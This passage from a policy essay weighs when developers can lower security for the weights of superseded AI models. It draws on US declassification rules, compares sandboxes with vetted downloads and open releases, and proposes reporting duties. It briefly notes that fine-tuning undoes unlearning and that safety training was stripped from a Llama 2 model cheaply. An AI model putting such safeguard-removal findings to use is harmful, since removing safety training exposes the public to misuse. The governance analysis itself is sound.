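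The company should record the tests it ran, the exact public models it used for comparison, the copies the downgrade covers, who approved the downgrade, and what finding would reverse it. Without this record, a security engineer who reads about a new elicitation technique three years later cannot tell whether it undermines the downgrade.

A company can reverse a downgrade in protection as long as nobody has stolen the weights in the meantime, but it can't reverse publication. A sensible standard for publishing would therefore require public models to do more than match the old one. For instance, they might need to have been clearly more capable in every dangerous domain for six months. The six months is a guess, but it would give researchers some time to notice if a new technique worked unusually well on the old model.

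### Triggers based on dates and on evidence

A developer could avoid most of this work by lowering tiers on fixed dates, which are hard to dispute but a poor guide to hazard. If every model dropped one tier a year after launch, the flagship in the example would reach tier 3 after two years, although its safety score was still 4. A harmless model whose commercial score fell to 1 within a year would still be in tier 4 at the end of that year, and the company would waste money protecting it.

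An evidence-based trigger lowers the tier only when tests justify it, but a busy company can put off the tests for years. Combining scheduled reviews with evidence-based decisions seems best. The developer would review each old model at least once a year, and sooner if a much stronger open model or a new elicitation technique appeared.

If the protection tier falls automatically when a company misses a review, the company can save money by doing nothing. Keeping the tier in place until the company produces the evidence means it has to keep paying for the protection, which gives the people who want the savings a reason to get the tests done.

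### How the US government lets secrets expire

The US government has used both kinds of trigger to declassify information for decades. Under Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), an official who classifies information must set a date or event for its declassification. Agencies must also declassify it as soon as it stops meeting the standard for classification, which is an evidence-based trigger. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them.

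Agencies can exempt information from declassification if it would help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction. An agency has to propose the exemption at least a year before declassification is due, explain it, and name a later date or verifiable event for declassification. An interagency panel can refuse the request. Most exempt records lose their protection when they are 50 years old, except those that would reveal key design concepts of such weapons.

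The order was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) updated its list of approved exemptions. The interagency panel that approves the exemptions applies stricter criteria at 50 years and again at 75. At 75 years, only the CIA and the Office of the Secretary of Defense still have approval to use the exemption for weapons of mass destruction.

Age alone therefore ends secrecy for most records, but not for those that could help someone cause mass casualties. Governments reached this result long before there were AI weights to store, and taking the higher of C and S gives the same result for old models.

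The system's record also shows why evidence-based triggers need deadlines. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that the interagency panel has more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of them because an agency failed to respond or decide on time. The 25-year deadline at least forces agencies to act. Records from 2001 reach it on 31 December 2026, and the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes growing public attention to records of the September 11 attacks as that date approaches.

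Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, and its classification does not expire automatically. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the official deciding whether to classify it must consider, among other things, whether it is already so widely known that secrecy would look foolish and whether it would significantly help an adversary build a nuclear weapon. A developer should ask similar questions about old weights, which makes nuclear secrecy a better model than the 25-year rule.

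The classification order's defaults and timescale do not suit AI models. Government agencies tend to keep too much secret, so the order favours openness. Officials who have significant doubt about the right level must choose the lower one, and a missed review usually ends in declassification. AI companies have a financial reason to protect old models too little, so they should choose the higher level when in doubt, and a missed review should leave the protection in place. A 25-year rule would also be too long, since it would keep the original GPT-4 private until 2048.

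Nobody can reliably remove hazardous knowledge from a model and release the rest, the way an agency can black out a dangerous paragraph in a document. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" such knowledge, but Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone the effects of state-of-the-art methods.

The order does not automatically declassify information when it leaks, but once anyone can download a model's weights, guarding the remaining copies achieves nothing. If only one criminal group has stolen the weights, guarding the other copies still keeps them from everyone else.

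Under the order, a document that draws on several classified sources takes the longest period of secrecy among them. A similar rule would work well for model weights. A fine-tuned copy should start in the tier of the model it came from and move down only after its own review.

None of these procedures can stop a president who wants to release something. In the summer of 2026, Donald Trump said that one of his officials, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported fears that intelligence secrets would come out. A chief executive could override a company's tiers just as easily, unless the board or a regulator had the power to object.

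### Between secrecy and publication

A developer can give people some use of an old model without publishing its weights. The options differ mainly in who gets a copy.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights | What users can do | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised research | The developer | Study the model's internals and take away results | Yes |
| Hosted access | The developer or its cloud partner | Send prompts, subject to screening | Yes |
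| Vetted download | The developer and approved institutions | Anything the recipient's agreement allows, and in practice more | Only if every recipient deletes its copy |
| Open-weight release | Anyone | Anything | No |

Supervised access suits research on a model's internals, and the model can stay in a high protection tier throughout. Hosted access keeps the weights on a live server, so a developer should not weaken security just because few people use the model.

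Özcan and colleagues suggest vetted downloads for models that are too risky to publish but valuable to science. They point to dbGaP and UK Biobank, which share sensitive biomedical data with approved researchers under security conditions. They also suggest sandboxes, where researchers can work with a model without receiving the raw weights. They warn that both arrangements need ongoing funding and staff.

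For a dangerous model, the sandbox is a much better choice. Suppose a developer sends the weights to 20 universities, and each has a 2% chance of losing them to a thief in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 33%. A leak of biomedical data can seriously harm the people in the database, but a thief can't use the data to attack strangers, as they might with a stolen model.

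Two proposals from 2026 build such steps into a general scheme. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can publish green-zone models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models. Their example of staging is GLM-5.3, whose developer, Z.AI, helped write the framework. Z.AI gave the model to vetted security partners first, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights last. GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, so the staging at best gave defenders a head start before attackers could get the same capability.

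Toh and Jain would leave modest models open to everybody, require registration and identity checks for stronger ones, and allow only vetted organisations to use the most capable models, whose weights would stay private. They describe the top tier as being at or near the frontier, but an old model can fall behind the frontier without becoming any safer. They partly avoid this problem by relying mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities to separate the upper two tiers.

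Another of their rules may be too strict. If people have shown that a system's safeguards can be removed, the system gets the narrowest access in its tier or moves up a tier provisionally. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. If nearly every open model fails this test, the rule can't help a regulator distinguish between them.

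### Objections

Keeping a retired model in tier 4 need not be expensive, because offline storage can provide strong protection cheaply. Tier 4 is more expensive for a superseded model that is still on sale, because strict security slows down the staff who run it. The developer can retire such a model sooner or pay for tests that might justify moving it to a lower tier. Small companies may not be able to afford full tests in every domain unless a public body tests the leading open models for them.

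A more serious worry is that caution will become a habit. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) describes how this happened in government. In 2017 officials made 58,501 original decisions to classify information and 49 million further decisions that applied or copied them, more than 800 for each original. The oversight office has published no government-wide count since, because the agencies' data were too poor. An AI company has only dozens of old models to review, so it should be able to examine each one properly. But its staff may still reason, as officials do, that nobody gets blamed for keeping something restricted.

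Harper proposes that agencies spend 10% of what secrecy costs them on declassification. An AI company could similarly set aside a share of its protection costs for testing old models. If strict protection costs an extra $30 million a year, as in the earlier invented example, 10% of that would pay for a $9 million round of tests every three years. Outsiders could also request reviews. Any American citizen can ask an agency to review a classified record and can appeal if the agency refuses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025). Researchers have no equivalent way to make a company reconsider an old model.

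S counts only the harm that a theft would add, so it falls to zero when public models are as useful to attackers in every domain. Critics may also object that tiers will force companies to guard models that free ones have already matched, but that would happen only if S measured a model's danger against a fixed date in the past. The EU's exemption for models inferior to a public one serves the same purpose but doesn't clearly require comparing them domain by domain.

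The hardest objection to answer is that strict protection concentrates power. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights lower barriers for new companies, let developing countries help build AI and give more people influence over how it is governed. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some models will eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them, and they accept that this may be the safest course. Hosted access reduces the loss, but the company can still set the price and choose the customers. For a model that is ahead of every public one in a dangerous domain, strict protection keeps power in few hands, and the case for such protection depends on how much harm the weights could do.

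It is easier to stop companies from using safety as an excuse. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to restrain competition. A company may keep its weights private for that reason, but it should not present a commercial decision as a safety measure. One remedy, also part of the synthesis, is for developers to publish which of the two scores keeps each old model in its tier. If a company reported C = 3 and S = 0, researchers and regulators would know that only the company's own interests prevented a release.
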